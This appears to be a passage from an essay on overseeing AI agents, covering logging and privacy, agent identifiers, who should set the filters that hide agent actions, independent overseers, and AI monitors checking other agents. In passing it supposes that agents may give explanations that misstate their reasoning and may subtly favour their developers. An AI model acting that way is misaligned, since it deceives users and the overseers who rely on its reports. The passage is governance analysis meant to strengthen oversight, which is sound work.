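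Monitoring doesn't require a lasting log. A messaging service can block an abusive message without saving the conversation, and some cloud companies have offered business customers AI models on similar terms. This protects privacy but leaves no record to look at later. Google's "no-logging" option kept records for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote about it. If the only record of the bad merge had been kept under that option, it would probably have been deleted before the supplier asked about its money.

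According to Kolt, more visibility helps people find problems, intervene in time and judge whether their methods of governing agents work. Software can record its own actions automatically, which makes an agent easier to document than a human employee. But outsiders know little about how the leading companies design and test their systems. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached a decision, so the record of what it did to the supplier's account is better evidence than its explanation.

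The more useful such a record is, the more it can reveal. If an agent answers Maya's messages, does her shopping and books her medical appointments, its log records much of her private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use agents' records for unjustified surveillance, which would be easier than watching people directly because so much of the activity passes through the companies that run the agents. They suggest giving each overseer only the access it needs. A regulator might start with totals, then look at records without names, and get the names only after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator.

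Requiring identifiers can also concentrate power. If banks and shops admit only agents from approved companies, people will have to use those agents even if the companies keep excessive logs or the agents work badly in the user's language. A registry like the one in the AI AGENT Act could have this effect if joining it became expensive. Companies that rent out computing power could also monitor the agents on their machines, but there are so few large providers that they would be watching much of society.

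Chan and colleagues would reduce the danger by starting with voluntary standards, or by requiring identifiers only for risky services and larger businesses. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free certificates for secure connections. A similar body could certify agents' identifiers, so that a person who builds her own agent wouldn't need a large company to vouch for it. But certification wouldn't limit what a bank or shop does with the identifier.

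### Four answers to who should decide

Letting everyone see everything makes it hardest to conceal harm. This works tolerably well on Wikipedia, where edits are already public and any reader can fix a mistake. Opening the company's records in the same way would expose suppliers' bank details and staff correspondence. It would also give reviewers more changes than they can read, and they miss harmful ones even among those they read. For records that the public may properly see, it is therefore more useful to let everyone look up any change than to show them every change by default.

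If each reader controls the filter, someone hunting vandalism can hide bots' changes while a bot's operator can view only those changes. Nobody has to accept the platform's view of what is interesting. But readers choose for their own convenience, and nobody is responsible for the changes that all of them hide. Suppose ten people watch the same list, and each has an independent 90% chance of leaving the default filter on. The chance that none of them sees the hidden changes is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It would be higher among colleagues who copy each other's settings. Readers can also choose only from the changes that the platform sends them.

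A platform can make one careful decision for everyone and change it quickly in an emergency, as Wikipedia's developers did when bot edits overwhelmed the mail servers. It also has more information than any one reader. But it may have a stake in the result. Chan and colleagues worry that agents could subtly favor their developers, as some large platforms favor their own products. A marketplace with its own shopping agent could classify that agent's mistakes as routine and hide them, while showing every mistake by a competitor's agent. Readers could not discover this unless they could switch the filter off or an outsider could inspect it. The platform would be easier to trust with the default if it also published the filtering rule.

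The fourth option is to filter the public view and let an independent overseer see everything, roughly as exchanges do. Suppliers' details stay private, reviewers get a shorter list, and an agent's label doesn't automatically expose it to worse treatment. This is the best of the four options for records that can't be public.

An overseer needs more than access. Someone who may see 10,000 changes a day won't read them all, and under MiFID II the authorities receive the flags only when they ask. Overseers need samples, complaints or unusual patterns to tell them where to look. They also need the power to act. Monitoring identifies problems but doesn't prevent or penalize them, as Kolt points out, so the German supervisor's power to prohibit a strategy matters as much as the flag. Stein and colleagues report that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths,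 though only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective steps.

The overseer may not be very independent either. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring paid for by the industry can be poor, and that promising companies complete confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety. An overseer that held everyone's records would also attract thieves, so it should leave most records with the operators and demand them when necessary, provided the operators can't alter them in the meantime. It could also publish totals of the harm it finds, so that outsiders can judge its work without reading anyone's email.

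### When an operator decides alone

There are good reasons to let the operator of an AI agent write the rule for filtering out its actions. The operator usually knows better than an outsider which actions are routine. It also pays for the reviewers and often loses money when they miss something. Its records may contain trade secrets, and a company with six employees can't hire an auditor to approve every filter.

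The reasons for letting an operator set the filter are poor reasons to let it also decide whether anyone can check what the filter hides. If the filter hides the bad merge and nobody else can obtain the record, the company may insist, and even believe, that it paid the supplier correctly. Kolt describes monitoring as a way to close the gap between what an agent knows and what the person it works for knows. An operator with sole control of the filter can widen a similar gap between itself and its overseer.

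A company can divide these powers internally at little expense. The finance department could propose the filter, while an internal auditor could read the rule, switch it off and draw the sample of hidden changes. Under CME's rules, the person who enters an order must not be able to modify the times in its audit trail. Similarly, the department that runs the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log or the filter's history.

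The company could have a second AI agent check the hidden changes, which costs less than hiring people. Kolt calls this approach promising but potentially perilous. The second agent can fail in the same ways as the first, and people may rely on both more heavily because one is supposed to check the other. The second agent can help an auditor find suspicious changes, but the auditor still needs to review some of the changes that both agents labeled harmless.

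An internal auditor also works for the company and may hesitate to embarrass it. Where hidden actions could harm outsiders' finances, health or jobs, an outside overseer should be able to demand the records and choose which ones to inspect. The supplier should also be able to obtain the entries about its own account, but not anyone else's. Chan and colleagues note that people harmed by an agent may lack the power to intervene even when they know what it did, so the supplier also needs someone who can order a correction.

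Far fewer safeguards are necessary when nobody else can be harmed. If Maya's agent sorts photos on her own computer, she is the operator, the reviewer and the only person it could harm, so she can hide as much of its work as she likes. If it starts posting the photos online, the friends who appear in them need a way to find out which ones it posted and have them taken down.
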